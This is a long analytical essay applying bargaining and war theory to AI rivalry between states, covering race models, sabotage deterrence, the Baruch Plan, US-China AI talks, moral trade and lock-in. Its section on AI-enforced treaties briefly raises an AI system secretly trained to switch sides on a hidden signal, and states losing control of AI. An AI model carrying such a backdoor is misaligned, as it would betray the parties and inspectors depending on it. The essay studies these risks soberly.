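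In the second case, a better deal would give each side 5 units instead of 4.9. Belmark would take everything available now and 4 of the 9 later units. But Belmark knows before it signs that, when the later period arrives, Ardenia could expect 8 units from fighting and only 5 from keeping its word.

Lock-in affects *F*. In most disputes the loser can hope to recover within a generation, so the result decides only a limited part of the future. If the winner could use AI to make its victory permanent, the result would decide much more. If Belmark believes that the first superintelligence will settle everything, it has the same reason to attack whether or not that belief is true.

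The numbers leave out how destructive a modern war could be. If a fight did 2 units of damage to each side, Belmark would get 3 by fighting now and between 1 and 3.9 by waiting, depending on how hard Ardenia bargained later. If the damage were more than 4, Belmark would wait even on the worst terms. Fear of nuclear war may have kept the peace in this way, but covert sabotage exposes an attacker to much less harm, so the attacker has less reason to hold back.

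Ardenia could also keep Belmark strong. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, other powers expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. If Ardenia shared enough chips and model weights to keep Belmark's later chance at 0.43, Belmark could gain slightly more by waiting than by fighting, and Ardenia would also do better than in an immediate war. Another hope is that AI systems could one day enforce treaties, which no authority does now.

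### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should become king of Spain. The throne could not be divided, and an alignment target can look equally indivisible, because one system cannot both obey its board in everything and refuse all weapons work. Fearon finds indivisibility a logically possible but unconvincing explanation for war, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for building contracts.

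Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when the stake is indivisible, there are deals that both sides prefer to war. If Ardenia and Belmark are evenly matched, tossing a coin to decide who sets the alignment target gives each the same chance of winning as a fight would, without the losses of war. But if Belmark loses the toss, again nobody can enforce its promise to accept the result.

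### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this difficulty in 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. A committee led by the senior American diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Inspectors would have struggled to tell a peaceful national plant from a military one, but under this plan they would not have needed to, because any such plant under national ownership would have been a violation.

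Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no state could veto them. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations, so the veto was its main protection there. Acheson and Lilienthal had thought the addition pointless, since a great power that broke the treaty would probably face war whatever the voting rules.

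The two governments also disagreed about who should give up what first. Baruch wanted the system of control in place before the United States gave up its bombs, which would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a treaty that would ban the weapons, require the destruction of existing ones within three months, and leave detailed controls for later. That would have removed the American advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Smaller steps might have helped, but American scientists would still have known how to make bombs after the existing ones were destroyed.

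At the end of the year, the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a deal was possible. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that Stalin was determined to have his own weapon, whatever the Americans offered. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) puts more of the blame on Washington, which overestimated how long its monopoly would last and so saw little need to compromise. Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) concludes that neither government would take the risks that the other's terms required.

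Holloway's evidence suggests that agreement was unlikely on Baruch's terms, though it cannot show how Stalin would have responded to a different offer. Both of Fearon's main mechanisms seem to have played a part. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Stalin had spies inside the project and good reason to expect one sooner, but he could hardly have corrected Groves without exposing them.

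### Racing at the expense of safety

If talks fail, the sides may race instead of fighting. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race in which each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and its speed is its capability minus *s*. The fastest team wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise a disaster occurs, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

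What the teams choose depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | Safety of the winning team (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | μ/(*ne*) |
| Only its own capability, *c* | *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) |
| Every team's capability | Leader's margin over the second team, divided by *e* |

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to an average of 67 per cent if each learns its own capability, and to 67 per cent if both capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking risks that would matter only if it won. Information increases the danger because a team that learns a rival is close behind has to be less cautious to stay ahead.

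Neither effect always holds. When enmity is 0.1 and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team slightly reduces the risk of disaster, from 39 to 37.5 per cent. The winner among three teams is likely to be more capable, and it gives up some of that advantage to be safer. When enmity is 0.5, two teams are safer if both capabilities are public (42 per cent) than if each team knows only its own (56 per cent), although the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own.

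The model leaves out the possibility that a reputation for safety attracts customers, and it assumes that every disaster harms all teams equally. It also doesn't let the teams negotiate, though its results suggest that they should negotiate about sharing the benefits of winning. If each team would receive a large share of the benefits from the other's victory, *e* would fall and both could slow down. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding partly relies on this. But the winner would hand over the loser's share only after the race, so the loser would have to trust the winner to keep its promise.

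### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is behind might instead stop the race by threatening to sabotage the leader's AI project. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other. Rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI, and because every state would expect this, none would try.

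*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this situation may arise by default. States might begin with cyberattacks and tampering with models, then destroy data centres or chip factories. They might attack because a rival could gain a decisive advantage from its AI, or because it could lose control of it.

In the worked example, a reliable threat of sabotage would help by stopping Belmark's later chance from falling to 0.1. Ardenia would then have little to gain by racing ahead, and Belmark would have less reason to attack early. But the threat has to remain effective as Ardenia's AI improves. If Belmark expects Ardenia to be able to defend its data centres by next spring, it has a strong reason to attack this winter.

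Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a state may not know how close a rival's project is to success, or whether an attack would set it back by years or only weeks. In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival has used its AI against anyone.

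Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines, and that states can make the lines clearer by talking to each other. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it does less to address the worry about early attacks, because a laggard can also see from a clear line when its last chance to attack will come.

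*Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacks on other countries' facilities and says it describes a dynamic that may soon exist anyway. The denial is partly fair, but the paper also advises states on how to make the threat of attack stable, and states that follow this advice would have to prepare attacks they hope never to carry out. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 dealt with a similar problem by limiting defences that might have weakened nuclear deterrence. An equivalent treaty for AI would require states to leave their data centres open to attack by rival governments while protecting the model weights from thieves, and it may be hard to do both.

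### One thermostat for the whole planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. No state has deployed it on a large scale. One large country could probably afford to do it alone, and the effects would reach everyone.

Martin Weitzman called the country that wants the most cooling a free driver in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). Unlike a free rider, which leaves others to pay for something everyone wants, a free driver pays for more cooling than the others want because it costs so little. If Ardenia wants 3 units of cooling and Belmark wants 1, Ardenia sprays until the planet has nearly 3.

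Weitzman proposed a voting rule whose threshold depends on whether too much or too little cooling does more harm. If an unwanted unit of cooling hurts a country twice as much as a missing unit, each increase would need a two-thirds majority, so that supporters outnumber opponents by at least two to one. Someone would still have to enforce the rule against the free driver.

Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, asked what would happen if the other country could cancel the cooling, for instance by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas. They found that this ability prevents the free-driver outcome, but not always with good results. The countries may agree on a moratorium or a joint programme, or they may enter a "climate clash", in which each works against the other. The outcome depends heavily on how far apart their preferred temperatures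 are.

A simple calculation shows how wasteful a clash could be. Suppose each country's loss is half the square of the gap between the actual cooling and the cooling it wants, plus a twentieth of the square of its own effort. Without a countermeasure, Ardenia produces 2.7 units of cooling, and the losses are 0.4 for Ardenia and 1.5 for Belmark. With one, Ardenia produces about 11 units and Belmark cancels about 9. The resulting 1.9 units are close to the midpoint between what the two countries want, but the losses rise to 6.6 for Ardenia and 4.5 for Belmark. Both would prefer a moratorium, under which Ardenia would lose 4.5 and Belmark 0.5. The countermeasure therefore helps Belmark only if it leads to a deal.

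Publishing model weights is another decision that affects everyone, and no countermeasure exists. The developer most willing to publish decides for all the others, and that may be the developer who most underestimates the harm, a problem theorists call the unilateralist's curse.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under a new format in September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except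 that the White House version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

Neither announcement defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. He also asks who would answer the calls. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calls for the next round to settle which events each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

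The channel is meant for cases like one described by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, in which one country's AI agents get into the other's sensitive infrastructure and the first country's government has to show that it did not order an attack. Fearon's work suggests that a phone call alone would achieve little, because a real attacker would also claim the intrusion was an accident. The government would be more convincing if it also shared the agents' records or helped to shut the agents down, but it might hesitate to hand over records that showed what its systems could do.

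On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the race model, this looks safer than exchanging information about capabilities. Better tests could make it easier to be cautious without revealing to either side how close its rival was, though test results could easily reveal both sides' positions.

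Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or what counts as a major military action. An unwritten promise that nobody can check does little to solve the commitment problem, although it may give officers on both sides a reason to resist handing such decisions to machines.

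The dispute over chips has meanwhile worsened. In the week of the summit, the US government tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. China threatened countermeasures. Such controls may keep dangerous capabilities from a rival, but they also reduce the rival's future bargaining power, which drives the laggard to attack in the worked example. China is building its own chips and is much less desperate than Belmark, and there is no public evidence that it is considering an attack.

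Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Officials had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), less than four weeks before their trade truce expires.

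## What a settlement between different visions can look like

Even if Ardenia and Belmark know each other's strength and can rely on each other's promises, they still have to choose one of the many deals that both prefer to fighting. The choice is hardest when they disagree about what the technology is for. Ardenia might want a system that makes its citizens as rich as possible, while Belmark might want one that leaves most of life unchanged.

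### Four kinds of settlement

The two states could divide something, such as territory, revenue or computing time, and each follow its own rules within its share. They would then not have to agree about values. They could also trade across issues, so that Ardenia might give way on the one-year pause, which it minds only a little, if Belmark gave way on exports. They could adopt a mixed policy that applies to both, such as an alignment target that gives some weight to growth and some to tradition. Or they could agree only on a procedure for deciding, such as a vote, arbitration or a coin toss.

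Some decisions, like whether to publish the model weights, have to be the same for everyone, so the partners can't settle them by division. A mixed policy sometimes works. For example, the partners could publish an older model or give only vetted researchers access to the new one. But a compromise can be worse than either side's first choice, as when a system has two contradictory sets of instructions. Then it is usually better to let one side have its way and compensate the other on a different issue. If they have nothing suitable to trade, they can still agree on a fair procedure for deciding.

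The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, compares compensation with a lottery. He imagines two people who could spend an afternoon on their separate moral projects or team up on one of them. Suppose each person values the afternoon at 10 if they work apart, at 18 if both work on that person's project and at 8 if both work on the other's. Neither would agree to join the other's project outright, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 13 for each. They might do better if they chose the first person's project and she redirected some of her charitable donations in return. If that lowered the value of the deal by 4 for her and raised it by 7 for her partner, they would end up with 14 and 15. The partner would also have less reason to back out than the loser of a coin toss.

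### Earth, space and the fallback position

Ardenia and Belmark now have to settle who controls Earth and who controls the resources of space. Ardenia values Earth at 80 and space at 20, and Belmark values them the other way round. If they split both equally, each gets 50. If Ardenia takes Earth and Belmark takes space, each gets 80.

Bargaining theorists have proposed rules for choosing one deal from all the possible ones. The rules depend on the fallback position, which is what each side gets if they don't agree. If a deal is worth *u* to a side and its fallback is worth *d*, the solution that John Nash published in 1950 is the deal that maximises

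(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. No available alternative to the outcome it selects would help one side without hurting the other. Sides in identical positions are treated identically. The scale on which each side measures value doesn't affect the outcome, and neither does removing options that the rule would not have chosen.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last condition in 1975, because under Nash's rule a side can end up with less when new options appear that favour it. They asked how much each side could get if the other received only its fallback. If this maximum is *m*, their solution is the best deal that gives both sides the same fraction of their possible gain:

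(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*m*₂ − *d*₂)

Suppose that without a deal the two states will fight, the winner will take everything, and each will lose 10 by fighting. If they are evenly matched, each has a fallback of 40. If Ardenia has an 80 per cent chance of winning, its fallback is 70 and the other state's is 10.

| Ardenia's chance of winning | Fallbacks (Ardenia, Belmark) | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
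|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 40, 40 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |
| 80 per cent | 70, 10 | 84, 65 | 87, 54 |

Ardenia, the stronger party, keeps all of Earth and also takes 19 per cent of space under Nash's rule, or 33 per cent under the alternative. Belmark loses between 15 and 26 units because war is possible, even though it never happens.

If the two sides are dividing 100 units of money, for example, both rules give each side its fallback plus half of whatever is left. A side then gains 5 by raising its own fallback by 10 or by lowering its opponent's by 10, so both sides have a reason to invest in weapons they hope not to use. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice. That seems right, but a deal that gives a strong state less than its fallback will not last unless someone can enforce it.

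### When one side's control harms the other

The example so far assumes that neither side minds what the other does with its share. But Belmark could put weapons in orbit, and Ardenia could fill Earth with soldiers. Suppose each side loses 60 when the other controls all of the domain that the first values less, and 30 when the other controls half of it. Specialising then gives each side 80 − 60 = 20. Splitting both domains equally gives each side 50 − 30 = 20, so specialising no longer has any advantage.

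No other division would help, because with these numbers the two sides' values always add up to 40, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Both would still do better than by fighting, which is now worth only 10 to each.

Limits on what each side may do with its share could restore the gain from specialising. If inspections kept weapons out of both domains and reduced each loss from 60 to 15, but lowered each side's payoff by 5, specialising would be worth 60 to each. The clause about weapons would then matter more than the exact position of the border.

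### Moral trade

Weapons inspections would not satisfy Ardenia if its objection were moral, for instance if it thought Belmark was mistreating digital minds in space. Ord argues that people can bargain over such disagreements too. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to help the poor. Both think the world is better for it. Direct opponents can also trade. Rebecca plans to give 1,000 dollars to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for it. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they send the whole 2,000 dollars to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Ardenia and Belmark could make the same kind of deal if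 each was about to spend a billion lobbying other countries, one for publishing model weights and the other against it.

There are few real examples. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in safe states and swing states swap votes. In 2012 another site offered to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place, probably because of legal doubts.

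Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat. Regular checks could help, as could a deposit he would forfeit if he ate it. She also has to believe that he would not have stopped anyway. That is much harder to check, and a contract cannot guarantee it. Similarly, if Ardenia asked for payment to keep its model weights private, Belmark could not easily tell whether Ardenia had ever meant to publish them.

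People might also start doing harm so that others will pay them to stop. Ord expects this to reduce the benefits of moral trade but not to make it harmful overall, because people would stop offering trades that made things worse. His reply is less convincing for states in a crisis. Once Ardenia is about to publish dangerous weights, Belmark may be better off paying, even if its payment encourages three other countries to try the same thing.

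### Could trade lead to a very good future?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers moral trade on a far larger scale. It starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people, even with superintelligent advisers, will both come to agree on what is best and want to bring it about. They put more hope in a minority, perhaps only one person in a million, who would do both and then bargain with everyone else.

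For example, most people might want a good life of a familiar kind, and the Milky Way would have more than enough room for that. A small group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible in the universe, might not care much where that wellbeing is. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. But if the majority found the utilitarians' plans for those galaxies repugnant, much of the gain from dividing them this way would disappear, as it did when Ardenia and Belmark feared each other's weapons.

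Groups can also share resources if one use satisfies both. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society whose members had plenty of both. This is much harder if both groups always want more resources and have very specific uses for them. For example, two groups that each want to build as many temples as possible, but to different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

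Trade between two such groups with equal resources could at best double what each gets, because each would then achieve almost as much as if it controlled all the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it matters a great deal what share of resources people with the right values hold before trading starts.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments about agreement and trade, but he still expects people to miss most of the possible value.

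### Threats, concentrated power and bad institutions

Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Whether he pays or not, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had never met. Whether Alice is making a threat or offering a trade depends on what she would have done without Bob, so Ord's second problem of trust applies here.

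Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. If a unit of resources can create 100 times as much bad as good, using 1 per cent of resources to carry out threats would cancel the value of the other 99 per cent. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do. Forethought says it has not studied the problem closely, and is unsure whether different groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats or whether such a system would last.

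Concentrated power makes trade less useful because if ten people control everything, a moral view held by one person in a thousand will probably have nobody to bargain for it. Spreading power more widely is not enough if the institutions are poor, because a majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Voters may also care more about showing loyalty to their group than about the result.

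The outcome of a bargain can also depend on when it is made. People who are still poor may settle for health, comfort and security, which would leave most resources for others. Once they have these things in abundance, they may want ever more of something else, and the same bargaining rule would give them a larger share. This is a drawback of delaying the division of space to allow a long period of reflection, although people who decided early would know less about what they were giving away.

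### Goods that everyone values a little

Large groups can gain much more from trade than two parties can, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In one example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulated copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of her own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, and cares nothing for copies of other people. Without an agreement, each fills her galaxy with copies of herself. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies that are each worth a thousandth as much to her, so she is 1,000 times better off.

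A second example includes ordinary needs. Ten billion people have 100 trillion dollars between them, and each person's wellbeing is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is her spending on necessities and comforts, *y* is her spending on copies of herself, and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. They spend the money as follows:

| Who decides | Necessities and comforts | Copies | Shared good |
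|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 400 dollars | Almost 100 trillion | 0 |
| Everyone separately | 4 trillion | 96 trillion | 0 |
| Everyone together | 1 trillion | 0 | 99 trillion |

Each person values a dollar spent on copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, so acting together makes the difference only because there are more than 5 billion people. A coalition of 750 million people with these values would spend nothing on the shared good. But Forethought thinks that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are also quite plausible, and at those ratios a coalition of 750 million could be big enough.

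Each person would like the others to pay for a shared good while she keeps her own money. Contracts do not easily solve this. If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one person can block it by refusing. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can hope that the others will manage without her. In future, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Forethought therefore prefers governments that share power widely and can tax people to fund the goods they vote for.

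The conclusion also depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to charity, however much good each dollar does. If they continued to do so, cooperation would make the shared good cheaper but would not increase their spending on it. Voters might also choose something worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, in which case spending the money on themselves would have been better.

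### One agent for two principals

A mixed policy becomes more complicated if the parties disagree about facts as well as values. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations deciding whether to share one very powerful AI system. The economist John Harsanyi's work suggests giving each nation's interests a fixed weight and having the system maximise the weighted total. Critch proves that this works if the nations have the same beliefs, but that if their beliefs differ, there may be another deal that both prefer.

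He illustrates this with a robot that has to divide a cake. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. With equal fixed weights, the robot always halves the cake and each gets 20. But they could agree that Alice gets all of it if it looks red and Bob gets all of it if it looks green. Each then has an expected value of 0.9 × 30, or 27.

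The general rule is that the system should judge each side's interests by that side's own beliefs and multiply each side's starting weight by the probability that side gave to what the system has since observed. Suppose Ardenia and Belmark start with equal weights. Ardenia gives each new version of the system a 90 per cent chance of passing its safety tests, and Belmark gives it 60 per cent. After three passes, the weights are in the ratio 0.9³ to 0.6³, so Ardenia has 77 per cent of the total. If the fourth version fails, Ardenia drops to 46 per cent, because it had given a failure only a 10 per cent chance. If the first ten versions all passed instead, Ardenia would have 98 per cent.

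Control therefore moves towards the side that predicts better, even though good forecasts are no sign of good values. Critch derives this from what the parties want when they make the deal. Each agrees to the bet because it expects to win. Someone who thought the cake equally likely to look red or green would expect Alice and Bob to get only 15 each from their bet, less than if they had shared the cake. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, since the parties agree only because they disagree about the facts.

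Critch also points out that his condition does not determine each side's starting weight. A system that served Ardenia and ignored Belmark would satisfy it, so the nations still have to bargain from their fallback positions, and each has a reason to exaggerate how strong its own is. The proof assumes that the nations know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell (2017) call this assumption critical in *Servant of Many Masters*. If superintelligent advisers led both sides to the same forecasts, the weights would stop changing.

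If Belmark's share of the weight fell to 2 per cent, it might prefer sabotaging the system to honouring the deal, so both sides would need a way to enforce the bet after one of them had lost.

### Treaties that AI enforces

Ardenia and Belmark could jointly build and inspect an AI system and give it the power to stop either of them from breaking their treaty. In the earlier example of a stake that grew over time, they could not agree to take 5 units each because Ardenia could later get 8 by fighting. If the system could prevent that attack, Belmark could trust Ardenia's promise and would have no reason to strike first. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that superintelligence will make "iron-clad contracts" possible in this way.

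*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that each state keep its own AI agents, but that developers design them to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This arrangement needs no central enforcer, though a state could still break the treaty with human soldiers or with agents without the restriction.

Both arrangements would require inspectors to confirm that the system in use is the one they examined, and that nobody has trained it to switch sides on a secret signal. If Ardenia's engineers did most of the work, Belmark would need its own experts to check the code, the training data and the chips.

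Each side would also have to trust the system's alignment, including in situations no inspector had thought to test. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, acknowledges that nobody has yet solved this problem. The hope is that developers will eventually be able to test AI systems in many simulated situations and perhaps read their thoughts directly. If they could, a state might find it easier to trust a jointly built system than a foreign government.

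The sides must also have no secret forces strong enough to defeat the enforcer. Looking for hidden AI projects would be a huge task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) gives some idea of the work involved by outlining a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early. The treaty would cover any computing cluster with the capacity of 16 or more H100s, a common AI chip, and a technical body would track chips. A council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously before a challenge inspection. If that rule also applied to inspections of the council's own members, either country could veto a search of its own territory.

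Even a perfect design would leave a dangerous period while the two states handed power to the system. If Ardenia disarmed before the system was ready, Belmark could attack. If neither would disarm first, the system might never become stronger than the armies it was meant to control. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the order of similar steps in 1946. A gradual handover might help, but each step would have to leave both sides safe enough to take the next one.

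If the system did work, it would enforce a bad bargain as firmly as a good one. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the weaker Belmark accepted a deal worth 54 instead of 80. Normally Belmark could hope to renegotiate when it grew stronger, but an enforcer would stop it from using that strength. The system would also enforce a deal won through threats, or an honest mistake such as a ban on dangerous biology that also ruled out a cure for a new disease. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that a very stable institution with poorly chosen and inflexible values could itself be an existential risk. The two states could also have the system enforce a deadline for renegotiation, but they would have to agree on that before giving it the power to enforce everything else.

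## How early choices become hard to reverse in technologies and institutions

An AI system that enforced a treaty would hold Ardenia and Belmark to a bad bargain. Rules and designs can also last without an enforcer, because people have adapted to them and would be worse off if they changed alone. Economists call a process path dependent if its outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone differently.

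### How a small lead becomes permanent

Suppose two incompatible AI systems, A and B, compete for users. Each new user makes a system more useful to the next, because engineers learn from its use and more people offer training for it. Users arrive one at a time in random order and keep the system they choose. For half of them, A is worth 10 plus the number of people already using A, and B is worth 8 plus the number already using B. For the other half, the values 10 and 8 are swapped. This is a simple version of the model in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

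At first everyone picks the system they naturally prefer, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Suppose A reaches seven users when B has four. Someone who naturally prefers B would now get 14 from B and 15 from A, so she chooses A. Everyone who arrives after her does the same, so A's lead keeps growing. If B gets three users ahead, it wins in the same way.

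On average, one system gets three ahead after nine users, and the chance of this happening within the first 21 is 94 per cent. Nobody can predict which system it will be. If Ardenia's government made the first two purchases and chose B both times, B's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 83 per cent. If the government waited until A was 103 users ahead, it would have to pay each new user more than 100 to choose B, even those who naturally prefer B. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) points out that small taxes and subsidies therefore have no effect after lock-in.

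In this example, half the users would have preferred the other system whichever one won. In Arthur's second example, the outcome is clearly worse than the alternative. Everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer chooses A because B, with no users, is worth only 4. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

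The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that an owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert describes the exchange in the survey *Path Dependence*. With Arthur's numbers, the owner would have to pay the first 20 users about 60 in total, a small sum compared with the later gains. But Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, and Puffert adds that people often cannot tell at the start which one will improve more.

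Lock-in also requires that extra users keep adding value. If only the first user added value in the original example, people who prefer B would never get more than 9 from A, and both systems would survive. The market for AI models looked closer to this case in 2026, when the lead changed within months. However, customers who have built their software and staff training around one model may find it harder to switch.

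### Keyboards, coal wagons and reactors

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the standard keyboard to the early 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Engineers later found ways to avoid jamming altogether, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY machines. Offices bought these machines because typists knew them, which gave more typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Rival manufacturers adopted the layout because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain.

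David identified three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of a system must fit together, as a keyboard must fit a typist's training. Costs must fall as more people use the same system. People must also have made investments they cannot easily recover or convert. He concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system".

His evidence that it was wrong included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. But *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version of their argument in Reason magazine, describes the faults in the Navy's study. Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak became 75 per cent faster, compared with 28 per cent for eighteen typists who had more training on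 QWERTY. But the Navy used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group and averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early scores alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment.

Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies putting the Dvorak keyboard's advantage over QWERTY at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. If retraining took 100 hours, a typist who gained 5 per cent would need 2,000 hours of typing to recover that time. Most people who know QWERTY are therefore right to keep it. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY to win. Early accidents may well have determined which keyboard people use, but the result does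 not seem to have been a serious mistake.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. But participants in a laboratory can switch products without having to retrain a workforce or rebuild a railway.

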